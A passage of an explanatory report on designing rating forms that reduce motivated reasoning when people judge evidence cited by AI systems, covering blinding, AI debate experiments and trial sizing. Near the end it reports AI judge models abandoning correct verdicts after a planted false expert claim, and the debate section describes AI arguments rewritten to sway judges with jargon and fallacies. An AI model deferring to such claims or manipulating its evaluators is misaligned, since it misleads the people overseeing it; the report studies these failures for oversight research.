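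Blinding also had an opposite effect that offset part of the benefit. Among opponents who gave the method the same rating, those who rated it blind judged the study about a quarter of a point *less* credible. Celniker doesn't know why. Seeing the method and the result separately may have seemed artificial, or people may have felt that having been fair once entitled them to dismiss the study.

Blinding had even less effect on people's beliefs about the subject. In one experiment, people who doubted deterrence moved about a quarter of a point further toward the study's conclusion if they had rated the study blind. The other experiments showed no reliable difference.

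A rating form should therefore lock the method rating before it reveals the result, and the dataset should store that rating separately. A developer who collects only an overall credibility rating at the end may lose half of the benefit. The form should also impose this order on everyone, because raters would probably not use an optional "hide result" button. Celniker cites a study in which people agreed that they ought to avoid potentially biasing information, but very few chose to do so.

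### Blinding in peer review and grant review

Peer review is a similar task. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* summarises research in which peer reviewers judged studies more favourably when the findings supported their own beliefs, theories or politics. Hiring experts as raters therefore does not remove the need to blind them.

Ballantyne and Celniker call information task-irrelevant when it is not good evidence for answering the reviewer's question. The same fact can be irrelevant at one stage and relevant at the next. For example, a study's result is usually weak evidence of whether its method was suitable, but a reviewer needs it to judge whether the conclusions follow. Ballantyne and Celniker therefore recommend hiding the result temporarily, a practice some journals call tiered review.

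*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a trial of this arrangement at the journal *BMC Psychology*. Reviewers decide whether to accept a paper from its background and methods alone, and check the results in a second stage. An earlier, small trial at a politics journal found that authors and reviewers could work this way and didn't mind doing so, but it didn't show that the procedure improves decisions.

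Hiding the *source* of a study is a separate step. Celniker's experiments did not test it, because participants could see the names of the university and the journal while they rated the method. But Ballantyne and Celniker describe a field experiment in which reviewers were more likely to recommend accepting a manuscript when its corresponding author was a Nobel laureate than when the author was anonymous or little known.

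Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, ran a larger test at a computational neuroscience conference. Each of 657 submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Like raters of AI citations, the reviewers never saw the full paper, only a short abstract and a two-page summary.

Reviewers who saw the names scored students' submissions almost a quarter of a standard deviation lower than other people's. Hiding the names shrank that gap by more than 60%, and the gap between high-ranked and other institutions by about 30%. Hiding the names had no clear effect on score differences between men and women.

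Uchida also followed the papers for five years and found that blind reviewers had not chosen worse ones. Their scores predicted citations and publication as well as the other reviewers' scores did, and the papers they would have accepted averaged about as many citations. Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

Grant reviewers are blind to the results because they judge a plan before anyone has carried it out, but they still disagree. Celniker cites a study of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health in which reviewers' individual tastes predicted scores better than the number of weaknesses they had found. Blinded ratings of evidence will probably also vary a good deal, so each item will still need several raters.

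### The value of knowing the source

Hiding a source can also remove useful evidence. Fabricated data can come with a perfect description of the method, and a reader's only warning may be that the same group has retracted papers before. An advocacy organisation may publish only the studies that suit it, which a reader could not tell from any single study.

Suppose that 80% of the studies from one source are sound, but only 30% of those from another. Suppose also that a rater who reads the method approves 70% of sound studies and 30% of unsound ones. If the rater approves a study and knows it came from the better source, the chance that it is sound is 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 90%. For the worse source, the same calculation gives 50%. If the rater doesn't know the source, and each supplies half of the citations, the best available estimate is 74% for both, which is much too low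 for the better source and much too high for the worse one.

Blinding had no measurable downside in Uchida's experiment, partly because reviewers had been using the names badly. Mistaken beliefs about quality explained some of the gap between students and others, as did other aims, such as choosing good speakers. The submitters were also a fairly uniform group, since most worked in the same field. An AI system, by contrast, may cite a leading journal in one answer and an anonymous blog in the next, so a source's record is much more informative and hiding it permanently would be a mistake.

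The designer can avoid most of this drawback by hiding the source only while raters judge the method. The table shows when each part of an item could appear.

| Part of the item | When to show it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | From the start | Raters need to know what the study has to answer |
| Design, sample and measures | From the start | These are what raters are judging |
| The result | After the method rating | Raters may welcome it or dislike it |
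| The AI system's answer | After the method rating | It usually states the conclusion |
| The study's title | After the method rating | It often gives away the result |
| Authors, university, journal, funder and web address | After the method rating | They affect credibility, but may hint at the result |
| The name of the AI system | Never | It has no bearing on the quality of the study |

On the last row, *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies that test medical AI systems, recommends hiding from evaluators whether a person or an AI system wrote an answer. It also warns that writing style can reveal the source, so researchers should check whether the blinding worked, for example by asking evaluators to guess.

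### Passages that give away the result

Celniker wrote the method and the result as separate paragraphs. AI systems tend to quote the sentence that states the finding, such as "Murder rates were higher in eight of the ten states with the death penalty." Deleting the result from that sentence leaves almost nothing to judge, so someone would have to write a new description from the original study:

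> Researchers compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states. In each pair, one state had the death penalty and the other did not. You will see what they found, and who they are, on the next screen. Going only by this description, how well could the study answer the question "Does the death penalty deter murder?"

After the rater submits an answer, the next screen would show the original passage, its source and the AI system's answer. The rater would then judge whether the passage supports the AI system's answer and how credible the study is overall. The first judgment requires knowing the result.

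Writing the description takes extra work, and the person who writes it knows the result. A writer who dislikes the result might mention the small sample but leave out that the states were neighbours. An AI system could reduce the work by writing a first draft, but it should be a different system from the one that wrote the answer, and a person should check the draft against the study.

The designer can check whether the descriptions give away the results by asking raters to guess the result after they have rated the method. With 200 independent guesses between two possible results, 43% to 57% would usually be correct by chance. A higher score suggests a leak, but it may only mean that raters know the subject. Outcome-switched studies avoid this problem because raters can't use their knowledge of the subject to predict which version they will see.

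Some passages don't describe a method. If an AI system quotes a newspaper saying that "research shows executions don't deter murder", the designer can look for the research or skip the method question. Inventing a method description would be worse than leaving the item unblinded.

### Two AI advisers instead of one

Blinding protects only the judgment raters make before they know the result. When they then decide whether to believe the AI system's answer, they may again look for faults on only one side. The interface can show them possible faults on the other side.

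In a proposal called AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Rahman and colleagues used both in their COVID-19 experiment. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. The table shows how often judges were correct before and after.

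| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate, before | Debate, after | Single adviser, before | Single adviser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over a single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views and about five among sceptics, though the sceptics' result was not significant. The difference arose mainly because a single adviser misled the mainstream group more often. Judges in that group switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and 9% of debates.

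Debate did better in this comparison partly because the single adviser was wrong about half the time. Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would produce more correct judgments than the debates did. An AI system in ordinary use may well be right more often than that. However, the main reason to employ raters is to catch the errors that remain. Judges missed 63% of the single adviser's errors, whereas only 30% of judgments after debates were wrong.

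The judges most relevant to motivated raters are those who started out wrong and at least 70% confident. A third of them changed to the correct answer after a debate, compared with 42% after talking to a single adviser, but this difference could be due to chance. Among confident judges who started out right, 13% changed to a wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after talking to a single adviser. Debate therefore seems better at protecting correct views than at correcting strongly held mistakes.

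Other experiments had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debates. On related subtopics it rose from 51% to 58%, which was not significant. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early experiments, in which people judged debates about a text, often found no improvement over simpler methods.

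*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier work with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An AI system can do the same by quoting one sentence and omitting the next. A rater who has only the quoted passage can't see what was left out, but an opponent with access to the source can point it out.

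### Judges and persuasive presentation

Showing raters an opposing case helps only if they choose the better argument, and they may instead choose the better-presented one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 369 people, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person read a debate between two AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. One system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly.

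In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The rewritten speeches kept repeating that side's opening points, argued at greater length, used fallacies or added technical jargon. They could belong to either the truthful side or the untruthful one.

The rewriting moved judgments toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48% compared with 63%), but this may be partly because people notice tricks more easily in an argument they already reject.

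The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick would probably have had less effect than the ones tested. Few readers of a detective story care which suspect is guilty, so the experiment measured weaknesses that a motivated rater would have in addition to a preference for one answer.

Participants were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two of the four stories, and those two may have been easier to solve. Randomising the order for each rater would keep it from favouring one side of an issue across the dataset, though it wouldn't make any single judgment more reliable.

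This experiment is compatible with the results on COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues showed that two advisers can be better than one that is often wrong, and Liu and colleagues showed that an opponent does not cancel the effect of a persuasive style. A designer who supplies an opposing case should therefore write both cases plainly and have someone check them for jargon and fallacies.

Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were correct 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a correlation, and people who had followed the story well may have found it easier to cite the evidence. But it is a reason to test a question that directs raters to the evidence, such as which fact about the study's method best supports each side.

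### Supplied objections and raters' own

Unlike a consider-the-opposite instruction, a supplied objection can give raters information they don't have, such as that states might keep the death penalty *because* they have many murders. It also spares raters from having to think of objections themselves, which can backfire if they find it hard.

However, reading an objection takes less thought than writing one. A motivated rater can look for reasons to dismiss it, as Taber and Lodge's participants did with opposing arguments. An objection will be easier to dismiss if it sounds like it comes from an opponent, since people find their own objections more acceptable than ones they attribute to the other side. "Neighbouring states may differ in ways that affect murder rates" is therefore better than "Opponents of this view would say that the study is flawed."

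Giving raters objections instead of having them write their own also makes their errors more alike. Raters who write their own will probably make different mistakes, and averaging their ratings will cancel some of them. But if they all read the same misleading objection, they may all be wrong in the same direction. One safeguard is to give each rater of an item an objection from a different writer or AI system.

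Full debates are also slow. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, so 1,000 items with three raters each would take 550 hours. A short written objection would take perhaps 20 seconds to read, or about 17 hours in total, but the debate experiments do not show that this shorter version works.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Suppose nine of ten equally good studies on a question agree. A screen that gives each side 100 words leaves out the most important fact about the evidence, which is the nine-to-one split. Raters who don't know the research may reasonably infer from the equal space that the evidence is evenly split. The screen also gives a rater who dislikes the correct answer a well-written reason to reject it.

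In the COVID-19 experiment, debate led judges with mainstream views to correct about 43% of their initially wrong answers, but also to abandon about 13% of their initially right ones. At those rates, debate would raise accuracy if a third of the answers started out wrong, but lower it if raters already got more than about 76% right. The rates would probably improve on easier items, because a false case is harder to make there, but it isn't safe to assume that adding a debate to every item can only help.

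The screen should not show an opposing case for a settled fact such as the boiling point of ethanol. On contested subjects, the safest approach is to show only objections to the cited study's method. "This study compared only ten pairs of states" is true whatever the other nine studies found, while "experts disagree about deterrence" prompts raters to guess how evenly the experts are divided.

Longer arguments may be more persuasive, which is a reason to give both sides the same number of words. But a writer who has to fill 100 words against a sound study will include trivial complaints, and raters may then give sound and unsound studies more similar ratings. The writer could instead state each serious point in one plain sentence and stop when there are no more. A sound study might then have three strengths and one weakness, and the writer must be free to report that there is no serious objection.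 Two experts with opposing views on the subject could check a sample of these lists, because the person who decides which objections are serious can also be biased.

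## Putting the rating task together and testing it

A form that used every intervention would tire raters and make it impossible to tell which step had helped. Raters would have to write about a part of life they value, read a notice about reviews, imagine the opposite result, look for a fair objection, read an accuracy prompt and go through a list of supplied objections. By the earlier estimates, an item that took two minutes would now take more than four.

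The table lists the candidates from most to least useful. The times are rough estimates for sessions of 40 items and don't include writing materials or reviewing answers.

| Candidate | Evidence on judging evidence itself | Replication | Extra time per item | Survival under repetition | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the method before seeing the result | Strong | Four consistent experiments, one team | A few seconds | Probably good | Raters miss flaws |
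| Known-answer items with feedback and payment | Indirect (headlines, political facts) | Several teams for payment, none for the whole package | 30 seconds | Good while the items stay secret | Raters learn the key-writer's opinions |
| Predecisional accountability | Indirect (other judgments) | Few independent attempts, some failures | 30 seconds | Fair while reviews continue | Raters guess the wanted answer |
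| Consider-the-opposite | Mixed | No significant benefit in the registered report | 45 seconds | Probably poor | Ratings drift to the middle |
| Supplied objections | Indirect (full debates) | Mixed | 20 seconds | Unknown | False balance |
| Perspective taking | Weak | One small experiment on arguments | 30 seconds | Unknown | A stereotype replaces the rater's judgment |
| Accuracy prompt | Very weak (mostly sharing) | Small effects on sharing, with some failures | 5 seconds | Probably poor | It adds nothing |
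| Self-affirmation | Weak | Little effect in 11 later experiments | 15 seconds | Poor | Raters resent it or rush it |

Hiding the result comes first because raters can't favour a result they haven't seen, whatever their intentions. Known-answer items come next because the designer already needs them to measure discernment, so adding feedback takes little extra work.

Accountability and consider-the-opposite rank close together. Nobody has tested whether accountability changes how raters judge studies with welcome and unwelcome findings, but reviewers will find broken items and copied answers even if they don't reduce bias. Consider-the-opposite targets the bias directly, and it ranks fourth only because its registered test was disappointing. Supplied objections can give raters information they lack, which no instruction can do, though nobody has tested the short version.

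Perspective taking ranks low because most of its benefits concern feelings about people. An accuracy prompt adds little when the question is already about accuracy. Self-affirmation is last because the larger experiments found little effect and because raters would run out of things to write about.

### Studies of paid online raters

Most of the experiments behind this ranking used students or survey participants. Crowdsourcing researchers have tried related ideas on workers who are paid to do small tasks online.

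*In Crowd Veritas* collects 11 countermeasures from earlier research, including clear instructions, a search tool that the researchers control, a request for evidence and a chance to revise one's answer. According to the thesis, these countermeasures still need testing in practice.

In the thesis's own preregistered experiment, 302 American workers judged whether political statements were true. On a three-step scale, they rated the statements about a third of a step too favourably on average. They also overrated statements more when they liked the speaker, with a correlation of .25. The thesis therefore recommends hiding the speaker's identity where possible. The correlation can't show that hiding it would help, but the advice is consistent with the argument for showing a study's source late. More confident workers made somewhat larger errors, so giving their ratings extra weight would be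 a mistake.

The experiment found no sign that workers favoured statements from their own party. This is weak evidence that they were fair, because some of the statements came from Australian parties that few Americans know.

The dropout rate is at least as useful to a designer. Of the 2,742 workers who started, 75% left before the end, nearly all of them by the first statement. That was 18% more than in an earlier version without two of the questionnaires and one of the rating questions. More questions may not improve the data either. In the earlier version, workers rated seven aspects of each statement, such as precision and completeness, and simple combinations of those ratings matched the experts no better than the overall rating did. A form for contested evidence should ask one or two questions about the rater's views and leave out the personality tests.

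The thesis recommends a controlled search tool partly because a verdict from a news site can influence the rater. On a blinded item, an open search would also reveal the study's result, so the form should make searching available only after the method rating. Delaying the result by one screen is less risky than permanently obscuring one side's material, because the rater can still see everything in the end. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, concluded that obscuring search results had risks and unclear benefits, and they preferred interventions that build people's skills.

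Reminders about bias have done little to change behaviour. Bredius (2023), in *Boosting Intellectual Humility to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search*, ran two preregistered studies with more than 500 people in total. Some read a short text on intellectual humility, some filled in a questionnaire meant to make them think about it, and some did both. All three exercises raised humility scores, but none significantly changed how people searched for information on debated topics. A trial that asked raters whether they felt more open-minded could easily appear successful even if their ratings had not changed.

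### Second thoughts about a first answer

Letting raters revise their answers can change ratings without improving them. Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, asked 949 American workers in one experiment and 910 in another to judge how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend within two years. Each defendant's profile gave six facts, such as age and current charge.

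Most groups made a first estimate and then a final one. In between, one group considered whether the risk might be on the other side of 50% and picked out facts that supported this, much like consider-the-opposite. Another group spent at least 15 more seconds on the profile, and others saw predictions from earlier workers or a statistical model.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy in either experiment, but they did in strictness. In the first experiment, people who took the extra 15 seconds predicted reoffending less often than people who answered once. In the second, which used a different mix of defendants, they predicted it slightly more often. People who saw earlier workers' predictions were stricter than most of the other groups, which is another reason to keep raters from seeing one another's answers.

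Median accuracy stayed below 60% in every group, so the profiles may have contained too little information for reconsidering to help. Most workers also had no stake in any particular defendant. The experiments still show why a dataset should keep both the first and last answers, and why a trial should report average ratings alongside the congeniality gap.

The changes were larger among workers who scored high on a test of reflective thinking. *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading* (Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study, found stronger confirmation bias among people who put less effort into thinking and people with strong political beliefs. If both patterns hold on a rating panel, some of the raters who most need a prompt will respond to it least. The link between less effortful thinking and stronger bias may not hold, since Celniker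 found analytic thinkers no less biased than other people when they judged a study.

### One item from start to finish

Suppose the AI system has answered that the death penalty does not deter murder and cites the study of ten pairs of neighbouring states. The table sets out a plausible task, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the rater sees and does | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
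| Notice | Reads at the start of the session that a reviewer may ask about any rating, and sees a one-line reminder above each contested item | Tested on other kinds of judgment |
| Method | Reads how the researchers compared the states, names one strength and one weakness, and rates the method from 1 to 7; the form locks the rating | Hiding the result: tested. Naming a strength and a weakness: inferred |
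| Reveal | Sees the result (a higher murder rate in the death penalty state in eight pairs), the quoted passage, the source and the AI system's answer | Tested for the result, inferred for the rest |
| Reversed result | Says whether the result has brought a new strength or weakness to mind, and whether it would have mattered had the result been the opposite | Inferred from consider-the-opposite |
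| Final ratings | Rates whether the passage supports the answer and how credible the study is | Partly tested: about half the benefit of blinding reached credibility ratings |
| Reason | Writes one line on what most affected the credibility rating | Inferred |

The consider-the-opposite prompt drafted earlier belonged beside the method question. Here the result can't have affected the method rating, so the question has a different job, which is to catch fault-finding that begins at the reveal:

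> You rated this method 5 out of 7. Has the result made you think of a strength or weakness you missed? If so, what is it? Would it have mattered as much to you if the murder rate had been *lower* in the death penalty state in eight of the ten pairs?

This wording lets the rater consider the result when judging credibility, because a surprising result can be a fair reason for doubt. It also lets raters report weaknesses they notice only after the reveal. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty both name the same weakness at that point, it is probably real, and the blinded description should have made it easier to see. The dataset can store the new point next to the locked rating.

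Every rater writes the final reason, even if their opinion of the study hasn't changed. If only those who changed their opinion had to write it, raters could save time by not changing theirs.

If the result can't be hidden in a passage, the form should skip the step that reveals it and put the earlier prompt beside the method question. If a passage describes no method, the form should ask only for the final ratings and the reason.

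The written answers and the extra question might add a minute to each rating. For 1,000 items with three raters each, that adds 50 hours of rating time. If only one item in ten is contested and the rest use the ordinary form, it adds five hours.

### Setting up the trial

Before recruiting anyone, the designer can look for obvious sources of bias using the 12-item list in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues. It covers, for example, whether workers could gain money or approval by judging some items differently, and whether they can see what others thought.

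The trial should assign raters at random to the ordinary form or the new one. Randomizing items instead would not work, because a rater who has just answered the reversed-result question may apply it to the next item without being asked. Both groups should work in the same weeks. *In Crowd Veritas* found that judgments collected close together in time were more consistent, so comparing this month's raters with last month's could make a passing change look like an effect of the form.

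Raters should answer the questions about their views before the random assignment, so that the form can't influence the answers. Since a longer form may make some raters quit, the designer also has to count how many quit in each group. If impatient raters quit only in the group with the new form, the raters who remain there will look more careful than raters in other groups, even if the form has no effect.

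Each rater could judge 20 contested studies, five for each combination of a sound or unsound method and a welcome or unwelcome result. A computer assigns each rater one of the four versions of each study, so ratings of the same 20 studies measure both the congeniality gap and discernment. The studies should cover several subjects, because a form that works for the death penalty may fail for immigration.

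In the new form, the result can't influence the locked method rating, so that rating will show no gap except by chance or through a leak. The design would therefore almost guarantee success in a trial that used this gap as its main outcome. The main outcomes should instead be whether the locked rating separates sound from unsound studies as well as an ordinary rating does, and whether the gap in the final credibility rating shrinks, because both are uncertain.

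Before collecting data, the designer should write down the outcome measures, the rules for excluding careless raters, the smallest worthwhile improvement and the largest acceptable loss of discernment. Otherwise the designer could easily try several measures and report the one that improved. *Selective Information Processing* (Capillera, 2025) is the registry entry for a German trial of interactive lessons about two biases, registered six days before the trial was due to start. It fixes the groups, the sample size and the main outcomes, but one of those outcomes is "(Social) media behavior and attitudes", which could cover dozens of questions, and the plan that might narrow it down is not public. A more specific outcome, such as "the gap in credibility ratings, averaged over both camps", leaves much less room for choice.

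In a paper in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), Chien-Ju Ho and Ming Yin propose randomised trials of debiasing in crowd work. They recommend also measuring the money and time debiasing takes and the burnout it causes. They point out that a debiasing step may make workers' answers less independent of one another. This matters because methods for combining answers often assume independence.

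### How many raters

By the earlier formula, a trial in which each rater gives one rating needs about 63/*δ*² raters per form for an 80% chance of detecting a change of *δ* standard deviations in the gap at the 5% level. Half of the raters on each form see a welcome result and half see an unwelcome one, so there are four equal groups, each with:

*n* ≈ 31.4 / *δ*² raters per group

Detecting that a form reduced the gap by 0.1 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual gap, would take 3,140 raters in each of four groups, or 12,560 altogether. Detecting a reduction of 0.25, half the usual gap, would take about 2,000 altogether.

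These numbers are high because a change in a gap is a difference between two differences. Capillera plans for 1,000 people in each of two conditions, enough to detect a simple difference of 0.125 standard deviations. The same 2,000 people, giving one rating each, could detect only a change of 0.25 in a congeniality gap. In a quarter of the sample, such as one age group, the smallest detectable change would be 0.5, the entire usual gap. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about which raters benefit, because it could detect an effect in a subgroup that size only if the intervention eliminated the gap.

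Repeated ratings reduce the number of people needed. If each rater judges *m* welcome and *m* unwelcome studies, the designer can calculate a gap for each person, and a rater's general harshness or generosity cancels out. The number needed is then:

raters per form ≈ 15.7 × (2*s*²/*m* + *t*²) / *δ*²

Here *s*² is the variance of a rater's scores around that rater's own averages for welcome and unwelcome studies, and *t*² is the variance across raters in the true gap between those averages. The table assumes *s*² = 0.8 and *t*² = 0.1. Both values are guesses that pilot data should replace.

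| Studies per rater | Raters per form, *δ* = 0.1 | Raters per form, *δ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,670 | 430 |
| 10 | 660 | 105 |
| 20 | 410 | 65 |
| 40 | 280 | 45 |

If each rater judged 20 studies, 820 raters could replace 12,560 who judged one each. The total number of ratings would rise to about 16,400, but there would be far fewer people to recruit and train. If the ordinary form takes two minutes and the new one three, the trial would take almost 700 hours of rating. A trial designed to detect a change of 0.25 would take about 110 hours, which is more realistic for a first trial.

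Extra ratings from the same person help less and less, because raters differ in how biased they are and you can't learn much about one rater's bias from another's ratings. Similarly, if the form helps with some studies and not with others, 20 studies give only a rough estimate of its average effect, however many people rate them. The analysis therefore has to allow for variation among studies as well as raters.

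The formula also shows that a small trial with no significant result rules out little. With one rating per person and 100 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the change in the gap is 0.2. If a form halved the usual gap, the trial would still find no significant effect about three times in four. If the estimated change were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from -0.39 to 0.39, so the form might have removed three-quarters of the bias or increased it by as much. Reports of such trials should give the interval, since readers may take "no significant effect" as evidence that the form doesn't work.

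### Overcorrection and the AI judges

A smaller gap could also mean that raters have stopped using information they should use. An experiment with AI judges, which are models that grade the work of other AI systems, shows how this can happen. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), the judges could run code, query databases and open files to check whether a task was complete. The researchers then added one sentence claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and found that it had failed or succeeded.

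The sentence always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it, so it was false whenever the judge had been right and true otherwise. In the worst cases, it overturned 40% of correct verdicts. The two Claude models usually checked the work, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert anyway. They also changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated longer.

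Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The table shows how often the sentence changed a correct verdict to a wrong one (harmful changes) and a wrong verdict to a correct one (helpful changes).

| Safeguard | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
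| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction prevented the most harm but also removed more than half of the help. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on how often the judge is right by itself, because the two columns are percentages of different things. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the misleading sentence lowers accuracy to 71.6%, and the instruction brings it back up to 78.4%. The instruction raises accuracy whenever the judge would be right more than about 58% of the time by itself. The evidence checklist does so only above about 85%.

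Only about a third of the helpful changes came from better checking, so some of the helpful changes that were lost had been luck. The safeguards may also work less well elsewhere, because the researchers knew what kind of influence to expect when they wrote the instruction and guidance.

A human panel faces a similar trade-off, although AI judges differ from people with views on the death penalty, and deferring to an expert differs from disliking a result. A rater who is surprised by a result may look again and find a real error, and a rater who recognises an unreliable source has good reason to trust a study less. A form that makes raters suspicious of their own reactions could discourage both responses.

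The trial can test for this by including a few studies whose source has a record of retractions. Credibility ratings for these studies should fall after the reveal. If they fall less with the new form than with the ordinary one, the form is suppressing a reasonable judgment. In the same workshop collection, Gianluca Demartini and colleagues argue that removing bias can do harm and that people should measure it and make it visible. For a rating dataset, that would mean keeping the unadjusted ratings and recording how many raters on each side produced them.

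An average can also conceal overcorrection. If half the raters still favour welcome studies by one point and the other half, anxious to seem fair, favour unwelcome ones by one point, the mean gap is zero. The designer should look at the spread of individual gaps as well as their average. Repeated ratings also help to measure that spread.

### Other harms to check

A trial may find no significant loss of discernment because the trial is too small to detect one. A safer criterion is that the confidence interval must exclude the largest acceptable loss. In a trial with 410 raters per form and 20 studies each, the interval extends about 0.07 standard deviations either side of the estimate, if raters vary in discernment about as much as in bias. Such a trial could rule out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations only if the estimated loss were no more than 0.03.

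Fatigue will show up as a difference between the first and last few items in a session, or between the first and third weeks. A trial that lasts one afternoon can't detect a difference between weeks, so some raters should stay on the new form for longer. Raters may also be inattentive from the start. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked 151 experienced online workers which software they used, and 85% named at least one tool. Many of these tools find and claim new tasks, and their alerts can interrupt the current one. A rater who stops between the method question and the reveal may have forgotten the method by the final rating, so the second screen should repeat the description.

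Raters may also paste the same justification into every box or have an AI system write more convincing ones. "Small sample," for example, fits most studies, so someone with 20 boxes to fill can use it in each. A search for repeated phrases will find only the pasted justifications. A better check is to give a reviewer one written reason and four studies, and ask which study it belongs to. If reviewers choose correctly only a quarter of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing, the reasons don't distinguish one study from another. The designer could then remove the box to save raters time.
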